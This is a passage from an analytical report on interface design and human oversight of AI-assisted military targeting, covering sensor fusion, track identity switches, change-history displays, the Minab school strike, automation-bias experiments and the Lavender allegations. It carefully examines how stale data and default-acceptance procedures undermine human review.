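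Averaging the scores is more cautious and gives 0.6 in this example, which is right for near-duplicates but too low for ten independent views. An operator could judge between the two if the display showed how different the views were, for example "launcher, 300 frames from one angle" or "launcher, 3 views from different sides". The second has far fewer frames but may be much stronger evidence.

### How sensor fusion produces one label

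Fusion combines reports from several sensors about the same object. A NATO standardization agreement, STANAG 4162, sets out a standard method for this, called the identification data combining process. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* explains how Airbus Defence and Space applied the method to naval and ground systems.

The software matches each sensor report to a track, then looks up how probable that report would be for each kind of object. If 10 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer a transponder query and 95 percent of enemy aircraft do, a missing answer favors "enemy" over "friendly" by 9.5 to 1. The software translates reports from different sensors into a common list of classes, such as enemy military or non-aligned civilian, and multiplies their probabilities class by class. It then uses Bayes' theorem to adjust the result for the mix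 of forces that planners expect in the area, the same kind of correction that the launcher detector needed when it moved to a new region.

The last step turns the probabilities into a category such as "neutral", "suspect" or "hostile". A table gives the penalty for assigning each category to each kind of object, and the software recommends the category with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose an aircraft has a 30 percent chance of being an enemy, and that the penalty is 1 for calling an enemy "neutral" or a non-enemy "suspect". "Neutral" then has an expected penalty of 0.3 and "suspect" 0.7, so the software recommends "neutral".

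Planners can prepare different cost tables for different alert states. If the state changes from peace to tension and the cost of overlooking an enemy rises to 5, the cost of "neutral" becomes 1.5 and the recommendation changes to "suspect", even though no sensor has reported anything new about the aircraft. An operator who sees only the new label could easily assume that it came from new sensor data, so a useful history records why a classification changed as well as when.

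### Disagreements that disappear in the total

Fusion can produce the same combined result from very different evidence. The table shows invented odds that each of two vehicles is a launcher rather than a truck, assuming the two types are equally common.

| | Drone camera | Radar | Radio signals | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vehicle | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 (89%) |
| Second vehicle | 32 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 | 8 to 1 (89%) |

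Both vehicles would appear as "launcher 0.89". For the first, all three sources favor that classification. For the second, the score depends entirely on the camera, and the radar suggests a truck. The operator should find out whether the camera or the radar is wrong, or whether they are observing different vehicles.

The second total also depends on whether the camera's score is calibrated. Odds of 32 to 1 correspond to a score of 0.97. If only 80 percent of detections with that score are right, the camera's odds should be 4 to 1. Combining those with the radar's odds of 1 to 4 gives a probability of 50 percent, instead of the 89 percent that the overconfident score produces. Bodenmüller's system accepts the output of camera-based target recognition directly because that output is already a probability distribution over types of object. But an object detector's scores have that form even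 when they are uncalibrated.

Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, uses a puzzle about two doctors to show a worse result. In a version with vehicles, a camera assigns a probability of 0.99 to "tank" and 0.01 to "launcher", while a radar assigns 0.99 to "truck" and 0.01 to "launcher". Each assigns zero to the remaining class. Multiplying the probabilities for each class leaves only "launcher" above zero, and rescaling the total to 1 makes "launcher" certain, even though each sensor gave it a probability of only 0.01.

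Farrell's method doesn't rescale. It gives "launcher" 0.01 percent and assigns the other 99.99 percent to the possibility that the right answer isn't on the list. That is a better warning, though the sensors could also be observing two different vehicles. The paradox depends on scores of exactly zero, which a softmax never produces. If each sensor assigns 0.001 to the other's top label instead, "launcher" gets about 5 percent, and "tank" and "truck" tie at about 48 percent each. An operator would still need to see each sensor's scores separately to know that the tie comes from two confident readings rather than one blurred picture.

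Before multiplying the sources' estimates, the NATO process compares them in pairs to find any class that is very likely according to one source and very unlikely according to another. It also checks the combined evidence against the expected mix of forces. Bodenmüller's system summarizes the results of these checks for the operator. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, by Stroscher and Schneider, describes an earlier prototype in a German air-defense control center. The prototype used simulated and live data, gave operators a recommendation with an explanation on request, and could alert them to conflicts. Stroscher and Schneider write that it detected conflicts reliably, but they give no figures. Bodenmüller withholds results for security reasons. Neither paper measures whether operators made better decisions.

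Like the frame-by-frame calculation, the process multiplies the odds from its sources as if they were independent. Two sources that each favor "missile" by 4 to 1 give 16 to 1 together, or 94 percent. If they share a fault, as Postol suspected of the two Patriot radars that reported a Navy jet as a missile, the figure should stay at 80 percent. Two cameras that run the same detection model may also make the same mistakes. Standards.ie's *STANAG 4162* (2009) lists a chapter on "fusion options regarding dependencies" in an edition of the standard that NATO has since replaced.

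A track's classification history can also be lost between platforms. Tactical data links such as Link 16 pass on the final identity, and Bodenmüller notes that the receiving unit then cannot assess what it was based on. He prefers to send each source's probabilities. Without them, even a well-designed display on the receiving unit cannot show that history.

### When a track moves to another object

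An identity switch occurs when the tracker attaches one object's track to another object. The track keeps its number, label and history, but these are now attached to the wrong vehicle. In the Vincennes incident, the aircraft's track number changed, and the old number came to refer to a different contact. In both cases, someone who relies on a track number can end up with information about the wrong object.

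Farrell describes a scenario in which a sensor identifies an enemy vessel, but its track later becomes hard to separate from that of a civilian vessel. An operator who knows about the identification but not the later confusion may attack the civilian vessel.

Suppose one track is 95 percent likely to be a launcher and another 5 percent. They cross, and there is a 30 percent chance that the tracker has swapped them. The first track's probability should fall to

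0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68,

and the second's should rise to 0.32. If the software can't tell at all which vehicle is which, both should be at 50 percent. Many displays would go on showing 0.95 and 0.05. A smoothed label makes this worse, because a sudden change in the frame-by-frame labels just after two vehicles meet is one of the clearest signs of a swap.

In Farrell's method, both tracks carry the combined, ambiguous identity until new evidence separates them. If a picture then shows that one is civilian, the software infers that the other is the enemy. This saves time, but it is valid only if there were exactly two vehicles and the identification from the picture is correct. If the aid mistakes the launcher for a truck, the software will assign the "launcher" label to the real truck, even though no sensor has identified it as a launcher.

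Tracks also break when an object goes out of view. Farrell recommends joining a new track to an old one when the movement and identity evidence fit, so that the new track inherits the old one's point of origin and suspected intent. A wrong join would give a farmer's truck an enemy vehicle's history. The display should therefore show where the software has joined two tracks, because a long, continuous history would otherwise look like strong evidence.

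### The Change History Explicit table and instant replay

Operators look away, answer the radio and change shifts, so they miss changes even when the display shows them as they happen. Researchers funded by the US Office of Naval Research developed a table called Change History Explicit (CHEX) to address this problem. Each row gives the time, the aircraft's number and a short description of what changed. Selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map and its other entries in the table.

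Smallman and St. John review two experiments in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*. In the first, students monitored simulated aircraft near a warship. Those with a conventional display correctly identified only 34 percent of the critical changes, and their confidence dropped after trying the task. With 40 aircraft on the screen, people identified changes 80 percent faster with CHEX, the change awareness tool, than with the conventional display. An ordinary list of changes, not linked to the map, helped less, and adding red circles around the changed aircraft brought no further improvement.

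The second experiment compared the table with instant replay. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes divided 35 members of the public among five displays. Each person watched about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, which averaged 36 significant changes each. The screen went blank five times per scenario, for 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. People with the replay button could watch the missed period at 20 times normal speed.

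| | Current situation only | Instant replay | CHEX table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant changes reported | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Seconds to report a change made during an interruption | 23 | 32 | 10 |

Replay was no better than having no help, and slower, because people had to wait for it and then still had to spot the changes. They still used it about 30 times per scenario. A version that marked changed aircraft with red triangles raised detection to almost 80 percent. For another group, the triangles stayed on the live map until the user reported the change. This group missed few changes but made the most errors, because the triangles showed which aircraft had changed but not how, and people often guessed.

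This suggests that targeting displays should not rely on a video clip alone to show a track's history. A clip can show whether a vehicle has a missile tube, but a line of text is a better way to show that its label changed from "truck" to "launcher" at 10:03.

The results probably exaggerate how much such a table would help in practice. The simulation's software detected and listed every significant change, so the table was close to a list of the right answers. Only about seven people tested each display, and the researchers had designed the tool they were testing. The table also listed changes in movement, such as a drop in altitude or a turn towards the ship, rather than changes in class labels.

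Class labels could be harder to list usefully because of flicker. The scenarios averaged 2.4 significant changes a minute, but if each of 50 tracks changed label every ten seconds, the table would gain 300 rows a minute. A label table therefore needs its own smoothing, such as a rule that a new label must last three seconds before it gets a row.

### What a track history could look like

Suppose the screen shows "launcher 0.89" beside a vehicle. Selecting it could open a record like this one.

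| Time | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | New track, "truck" | Drone camera |
| 10:03:05 | Close to another vehicle, possible identity switch | Tracker |
| 10:03:20 | "Truck" changed to "launcher" | Drone camera |
| 10:03:50 | "Truck", which contradicts the current label | Radar |

The label changed 15 seconds after the vehicle met another one. The drone may have got a better view, or the track may have moved to a different vehicle. The operator can compare the pictures from before and after 10:03:05, which takes much less time than watching the whole video.

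A label timeline would show a track as a strip colored by class, with gaps where the detector found nothing. It takes up little room and makes flicker easy to see, but it can mislead if it gives every moment equal weight. The detector often assigns early labels when the vehicle is far away and fills only a few pixels, so an early "truck" label may be weak evidence against a later "launcher" label from close up. Making the strip thinner where the vehicle was small in the image would help operators see this.

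Separate rows for each sensor would distinguish the two vehicles that both scored 0.89, but operators might still count the rows as independent votes. If two rows come from cameras that run the same detection model, the display should group them. Otherwise, when the model makes the same mistake on both cameras, it will look like two sensors agreeing independently.

A contradiction marker could use the conflict checks in the NATO process. It should state the disagreement, as in "radar: truck", because people guess when a mark shows only that something is different, as they did with the red triangles. A flag for a possible identity switch should name the other track and stay until new evidence shows which vehicle is which.

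Recent tracking software already produces some of the information a display would need to show these changes. The traffic-sign system keeps the last labels and scores for each track but outputs only the box, the track's identity and the stabilized label. *Albireo* counts the frames that have passed without a real detection. *TOC-Bench* (2026), a test for AI models that answer questions about video, flags a possible identity swap when a track suddenly jumps to a new position, and uses the flags to remove unreliable tracks from its questions. An operator's display could show the same warning, but a jump test alone would miss many swaps between vehicles that pass close together, because the position hardly changes.

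### Clutter and delay

One objection to showing these histories is that operators already have too much to look at. At ten seconds each, reading the histories of 30 vehicles would take five minutes. In *Getting Back Up to Speed*, St. John and Smallman (2006) accept that changes drawn on the map can hide other information, and they list the trails that show an object's past movement among the causes of clutter. They recommend keeping a list of changes beside the map and adding details only when the user selects an entry. However, the operator must then look away from the map to read the list and take an extra step to see the details.

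How much a display should show immediately depends on the task. In a later experiment on supervising a mission, people did better when new messages appeared on the map at once and only older ones stayed hidden. St. John and Smallman suggest that some clutter is worth accepting just after an interruption, when the user's main job is to catch up, but less so during ordinary monitoring.

For a targeting display, this suggests showing nothing extra while a label is stable and the sensors agree. When the label changes, a short note such as "was truck, 12 seconds ago" can appear beside it and then fade. A crew with one minute to decide could read that note but not a full record. The note should not fade if the change followed a possible identity switch, since time alone doesn't resolve the doubt.

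The full record matters most before a nomination. The operator is then considering one vehicle instead of 30, so ten seconds of reading is a small part of the work. Attaching the record to the nomination would also let the people who decide later see that a label was new or conflicted with the radar, without having watched the track. The ten-second figure is extrapolated from aircraft movements, so a unit would need to time its own operators and check whether they reject more wrong labels or only take longer to accept the right ones.

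## Age and source of the data behind a target record

A building's classification history may contain a single entry, made years ago, that records the site as a military base. The label is stable, no sensor readings conflict, and the coordinates, category and description are consistent because they all come from the same old analysis. An operator who checks the history will find nothing wrong, even if the base has closed.

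To spot an outdated record, the operator needs to know where the information came from, how old it is and who last checked it. If half a percent of a country's military sites change to another use each year, about 5 percent of the records will be wrong after ten years without a check (1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 0.049), or about 49 in a list of 1,000 sites. If someone had checked every site within the past year, at most five would be wrong, but the label "military base" would look the same in both cases.

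### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and attributed the strike to a targeting mistake. Officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. According to the legal website Just Security, the agency's label for the building dated from when it was part of a neighboring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military.

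The site had changed visibly since then. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, and images from 2016 show a separate school entrance and a fence between the school and the base, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Bloomberg's reconstruction of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, carried by the Los Angeles Times, describes a 2018 picture showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website, as Military Times notes.

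At least one US analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which planners use for targeting. A US official went further, telling the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). That difference matters because identifying the building as a school should take it off the target list, whereas a note about a new wall calls for another look. The official said the people developing targets did not know it was a school.

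It is less clear what images the targeting officials had. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that they used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But imagery of that age would date from about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already there. The images may have been older than reported or too coarse to show these details, or they may have shown a school that nobody recognized. In the last case, newer images alone might not have helped.

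### The target databases

The central database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes an earlier Los Angeles Times report. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the central one. The old data in the Minab case also had a precedent in Syria, where some target data in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

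People reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated the database. Showing when someone last checked a record may therefore not be enough. If reviewers compared the record with the same old images each time, every review would have given it a newer date without making it more accurate. The display would also have to show what the reviewer checked it against.

Under US doctrine, target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

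### Who or what should have caught the error

Many people suspected AI in the days after the strike on the school in Iran. Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role, citing the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who compile target lists over many years. According to these sources, the compilers missed changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

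By their account, the base would have been a deliberate target, which planners choose in advance, and reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly could have requested a software comparison of old and new images. Most of this describes normal practice, not what happened to this record. Albergotti also argues that AI probably would not have made the mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school. That may be true of software with the right data and instructions to look for such changes, but Maven was already in use and evidently did not prevent the mistake.

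Bloomberg's September reconstruction is stronger evidence because its sources, though anonymous, were directly involved in the Pentagon inquiry. They agreed that the data was old and said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg, as the Los Angeles Times reports, that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

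These accounts are compatible. People maintained the faulty record, and Palantir may have had no duty to check it, but some users may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. If Maven had no function for finding stale records, the absence of a warning gave no information about a record's age, and a line such as "age of intelligence not checked" would have made that clear to users.

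A July CNN report complicates this explanation. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform did have alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to Straight Arrow News. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, including the data on the base beside the school, was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first. That order makes sense for missile launchers, which can move overnight, but it left the records of fixed sites largely unverified.

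The New Indian Express, in an explainer on Bloomberg's findings, reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout the reviews. That is hard to reconcile with commanders overriding warnings. Perhaps the warnings appeared on one platform and later reviewers worked on another, or so many records had the same warning that nobody doubted any particular record because of it. Straight Arrow News reports that the warnings were about the intelligence on this site, whereas Aydogan says only that they were about Iranian targets in general.

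No published evidence shows that AI chose the school. Bloomberg's sources said that the site was already classified as a Guard facility when it was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and that it came out among the targets recommended for the first day. The software may therefore have affected the site's priority, but the false classification came from the database. None of these accounts includes a claim that a detection model mislabelled an image of the school.

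The Pentagon's full inquiry, which began in March and has been nearly complete for months, might settle some of these questions. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. Draft defense bills in the House and Senate include provisions intended to force its release. In mid-November, the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) were still relying on the "available evidence" in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, and news coverage up to early December mentions no official release.

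### Changes to Maven and to target reviews

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a second Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts decide whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity to the targeting process and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

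A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. No public figures show how many wrong records they miss or how many correct ones they flag. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 records describe sites that are now civilian, and that the software flags eight of these and 5 percent of the rest. Analysts would get about 58 flags, eight of them right. Checking 58 sites is much easier than checking 1,000, so the software would be useful. But two civilian sites would remain among the 942 unflagged records. Staff who had expected Maven to catch stale data without a clear reason would now have some reason to expect it, and might check those 942 even less.

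Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases. If an analyst resolves a flag on the platform but nobody corrects the database, the old classification could reappear the next time someone builds a target list from it. The correct information would then be in one system and the error in another, as happened with the 2019 note. The Yeshiva World reports that some defense officials and outside experts still fear that outdated intelligence will lead to deadly errors.

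### What a display could have exposed

| What the display would show | What it would need | Whether it could have helped at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the classification and of the images | Dates stored with the record | Probably, if people acted on it |
| Last human check | A log of who checked the record and what they looked at | Only if it showed that reviewers had used old evidence |
| Conflicting sources | The 2019 note | No, because the note was in an unconnected tool |
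| Nearby civilian sites | A current list of protected sites, or public maps | Yes with public maps, probably not with an outdated list |

The display should show separate dates for the classification, the newest image and the last edit to the record. "Last updated 2025" might only mean that someone corrected a spelling, while an operator who sees "classified before 2016, newest image 2019" knows what to ask for. But if 600 of 1,000 records are old and all have the same warning, a commander can't use it to choose which to check first. Software that compares old and new images could move old records with visible changes to the top of the list. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally request such a comparison after noticing an anomaly. Running it on every old record would not depend on someone noticing first. At Minab, it could have found a new wall and a new entrance.

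A display cannot show a note it never received, but it can list which databases were searched. A line such as "no conflicting notes in three databases, two others not searched" would have shown the operator that the absence of conflicting notes did not mean that all the sources agreed, although it would not have revealed the school.

A map of nearby civilian sites depends on similar connections. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that staff cuts under Hegseth stopped the center's work on updating it. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the wider civilian-harm program, which the administration ended in 2025, had called for real-time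 mapping of civilian presence before attacks. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one on it reviewed the Minab site. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have led to questions about the site.

Public sources could fill some of the gap. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts suggest automatically checking target records against services such as Google Maps and having people review any mismatch. Human review matters because public maps contain mistakes and an enemy could list a barracks as a school.

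A proximity warning could still have failed, because the school was less than 100 yards from the Guard installation. "School within 100 yards" might have led planners to use a smaller weapon but aim it at the same building, which the record still listed as military. The warning has to identify which building is the school. If one record covers a whole compound, the display should outline each building on the newest image and show that building's use and the date of the evidence for it.

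The earlier test for hidden history checks whether an operator can find a track's previous label and when it changed. An interface could have passed that test for the school at Minab by correctly showing that the label had never changed. An evaluator should therefore also test whether operators can find when someone last compared the record with the site, and what evidence that person used. A unit could build a practice target list that includes former bases in its own country that are now schools or housing, and count how many its reviewers catch.

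## Acceptance by default

The building in Minab stayed on record as a military facility because nobody changed the entry. Under default acceptance, a machine's label can stay in place in the same way, either because it stands until someone objects or because accepting it is easier than checking it.

### Four ways to make agreement the default

The simplest form of acceptance by default lets an action go ahead unless someone vetoes it, as Patriot's automatic mode does. Suppose an aid nominates 100 vehicles, 90 of them correctly, and the operator has time to check only 60 before a deadline. Of those 60 nominations, the operator approves all 54 correct ones and catches three of the six wrong ones.

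| | Nothing proceeds without approval | Everything proceeds unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Right nominations that proceed | 54 | 90 |
| Wrong nominations that proceed | 3 | 7 |
| Right nominations left waiting | 36 | 0 |

The operator does the same work with the same skill in both columns, so all four extra mistakes come from the rule for unreviewed vehicles.

An interface can also require one click to approve a detection but a written reason to reject it. If each reason takes 30 seconds to write, an operator who correctly rejects 20 of 100 detections spends ten minutes more than a colleague who approves everything. This drawback may be easy to overlook because developers can use the reasons to find the aid's errors.

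In batch approval, the operator judges the list as a whole instead of each item on it. An operator who correctly judges a list of 200 nominations to be 95 percent accurate, and approves them all at once, still approves about ten mistakes.

In the last form, a person or system passes on a label without its score, and the next person treats the label as fact. Suppose three people in turn review 100 wrong nominations, and each would catch half of those they checked for themselves. If all three checked independently, 12 or 13 would get through, compared with 50 if the second and third simply accepted the first person's approval.

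All of these are features of software or procedure. Automation bias is a tendency of the operator, who follows the aid's output, or lack of output, instead of checking other evidence. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute errors to decisions high in the organization, not to a biased operator, when standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training operators to be more skeptical would not prevent any of the four extra mistakes in the table.

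Researchers divide automation-bias errors into commission and omission. An operator makes the first kind by nominating a tractor because the aid labels it a tank, and the second by overlooking a launcher because the aid drew no box around it. A veto arrangement blurs this distinction because the operator can allow a wrong strike by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Operators who feel the same way may find it easier to let a doubtful strike proceed than to order one, though that research was not about targeting.

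### The nine-country aircraft experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants practiced five times with feedback and then judged ten aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. They could usually change their answer after receiving advice. The West Point cadets later took the same test, and Kahn and colleagues drew their comparison group from this experiment.

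The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, either well tested or still being tested, and either right or wrong, which makes eight conditions. In the ninth condition, there was no advice and the first answer was final.

People changed 23 percent of their answers after advice. They followed a human analyst most often when the adviser was well tested, but preferred the AI when testing was still under way. People who had got every practice image right changed 18 percent of their answers after AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for people who had got none right.

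Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index of AI background. Their main finding is that the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, rose to 25 percent for people with more, and fell to 16 percent for people with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

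The evidence that reliance rises with background is stronger than the evidence that it later falls. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the estimates for the most knowledgeable are based on few people. The fitted curve peaks at about 0.42 on the index, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so most were in the range where more background is associated with more reliance. The unadjusted averages, however, peak nearer the middle of the sample.

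A change of answer is not necessarily automation bias, because it may correct a mistake. The advice was right half the time in a choice between two answers, so following it blindly was no better than guessing. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes after AI advice that corrected a wrong answer rose with AI background, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. This is some evidence that knowing about AI helps people choose when to follow it.

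Participants in the experiment answered before they saw the advice, and their answer stood unless they changed it, so the experiment did not test acceptance by default. In an interface that shows the label "tank" beside a box from the start, the machine's answer is the default, and people would probably accept more wrong advice than the participants did.

### Cadets and specialists

Kahn and colleagues estimated that, on the easier images, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group followed it 18.2 percent of the time. The estimates adjust for practice scores, which partly addresses the objection that the cadets relied less on advice only because they were better at the task. However, five practice images are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may be incomplete.

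Kahn and colleagues also report rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent. Judging by the number of trials, these are percentages of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, and conclude that people were more inclined to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. If this is also a share of all trials, people rejected about nine-tenths of the correct advice they received, since only about half the trials had correct advice. The figure probably counts participants who had already given the recommended answer, and so had nothing to change, as rejecting the advice. If so, it is weak evidence of aversion to algorithms.

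Their historical example of such aversion is also doubtful. They write that Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected this. But Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had no such identification to reject.

Other research also suggests that people who know a task are harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested specialists on tasks that fitted their work, whereas five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The survey suggests that many participants had little reason to review the AI's advice properly.

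Targeting officers have expertise and good reason to be careful, which is grounds for some optimism, but being careful does not help with items that nobody has to review. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer.

### What is known about Lavender

The best-known allegation of acceptance by default concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. According to *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, the system rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, rather than detecting objects. The software learns the characteristics of known militants and looks for them in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists characteristics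 such a system could use, including often changing phones or sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant.

Someone then has to choose the rating at which a person becomes a potential target. Six unnamed intelligence officers told Abraham that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that 90 percent were correctly identified as affiliated with Hamas. The officers said the army then approved general use of Lavender's lists. For junior militants, they said, the only remaining check before bombing a house was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

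The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026 (IDF, 2024), it describes Lavender as a database that organizes existing intelligence. It says a trained analyst must identify every target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve it, and a separate operational commander decides whether to strike. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces the military's broader denial that it uses any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

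| Claim | Who makes it | The military's response |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender rates people from 1 to 100 | Unnamed officers | Calls Lavender a database and denies using AI to predict who is a militant |
| It marked up to 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | Denies that such a kill list exists |
| About 10 percent of those marked were not militants | Unnamed officers, citing an internal check | Gives no error rate |
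| A junior target got about 20 seconds of review | One unnamed officer | Says that analysts must examine targets independently |
| Officers used a lower threshold on days without enough targets | The same officer | Does not mention thresholds |

Some of the evidence does not depend on anonymous testimony. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI center, "Colonel Yoav", described a system that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it tries to predict who is a militant. He also said that people make the final decisions. The lecture took place before the war, so it does not show how officers later used the ratings.

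Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared its sources' accounts of Lavender with The Guardian, so the newspaper's reporting is not independent confirmation. The claim that officers had only seconds to decide is "likely incorrect", according to Kahn and colleagues. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and argue that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. According to The Jerusalem Post, the same investigation revealed that senior Israeli officers had debated whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

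If the officers' account is accurate, it describes default acceptance more than automation bias, because an officer without that bias could have followed the same procedure. They said they were to treat Lavender's output like an order, with no duty to look at the evidence behind it. One described copying and pasting from its lists into software that tracked when people came home. Another said he had added about 1,200 targets to the tracking software on his own initiative because the pace of strikes had dropped. Experts interviewed by +972 Magazine likewise attributed the deaths to human decisions.

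The 90 percent figure also depends on the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. Suppose Lavender marked 20,000 people at that threshold, 2,000 of them wrongly, and lowering it added another 17,000. Since the added people have lower ratings, perhaps only 60 percent of them are militants. The list of 37,000 would then contain 8,800 mistakes, or 24 percent, while officers would still be quoting an error rate of 10 percent. The category of operative was also loose. A source who had worked with the data team said that the training data counted employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry as operatives, which would make the software more likely to mark civilians with similar patterns of communication.

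### Does an approval step guarantee human judgment?

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Armed forces usually answer such worries by pointing out that a person approves every strike. That approval guarantees judgment only if the person has enough time, information from outside the machine's output, real freedom to refuse, and some way to learn about past mistakes.

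The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The cadets had at most ten seconds per image and could still compare a wing with a guide. Twenty seconds is enough to hear whether a voice is male, but far too short to find out who now owns a phone. Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds each, and 74,000 hours at two hours each, which 100 analysts working ten-hour days could finish in 74 days. Lubin, an expert quoted in Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*, suggests that the number of targets made proper verification impossible. It would have been possible with enough analysts, though not at the pace Abraham's sources describe. The military could answer much of this criticism by publishing how long its reviews took, which need not reveal any intelligence.

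Operators need information that can reveal the mistakes the machine makes. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 marked people are not militants, and 20 of them are women. Checking that each target is male removes the 20 women and leaves 80 mistakes among 980 people, so the error rate falls only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. One officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and checking for a male voice can't catch those mistakes.

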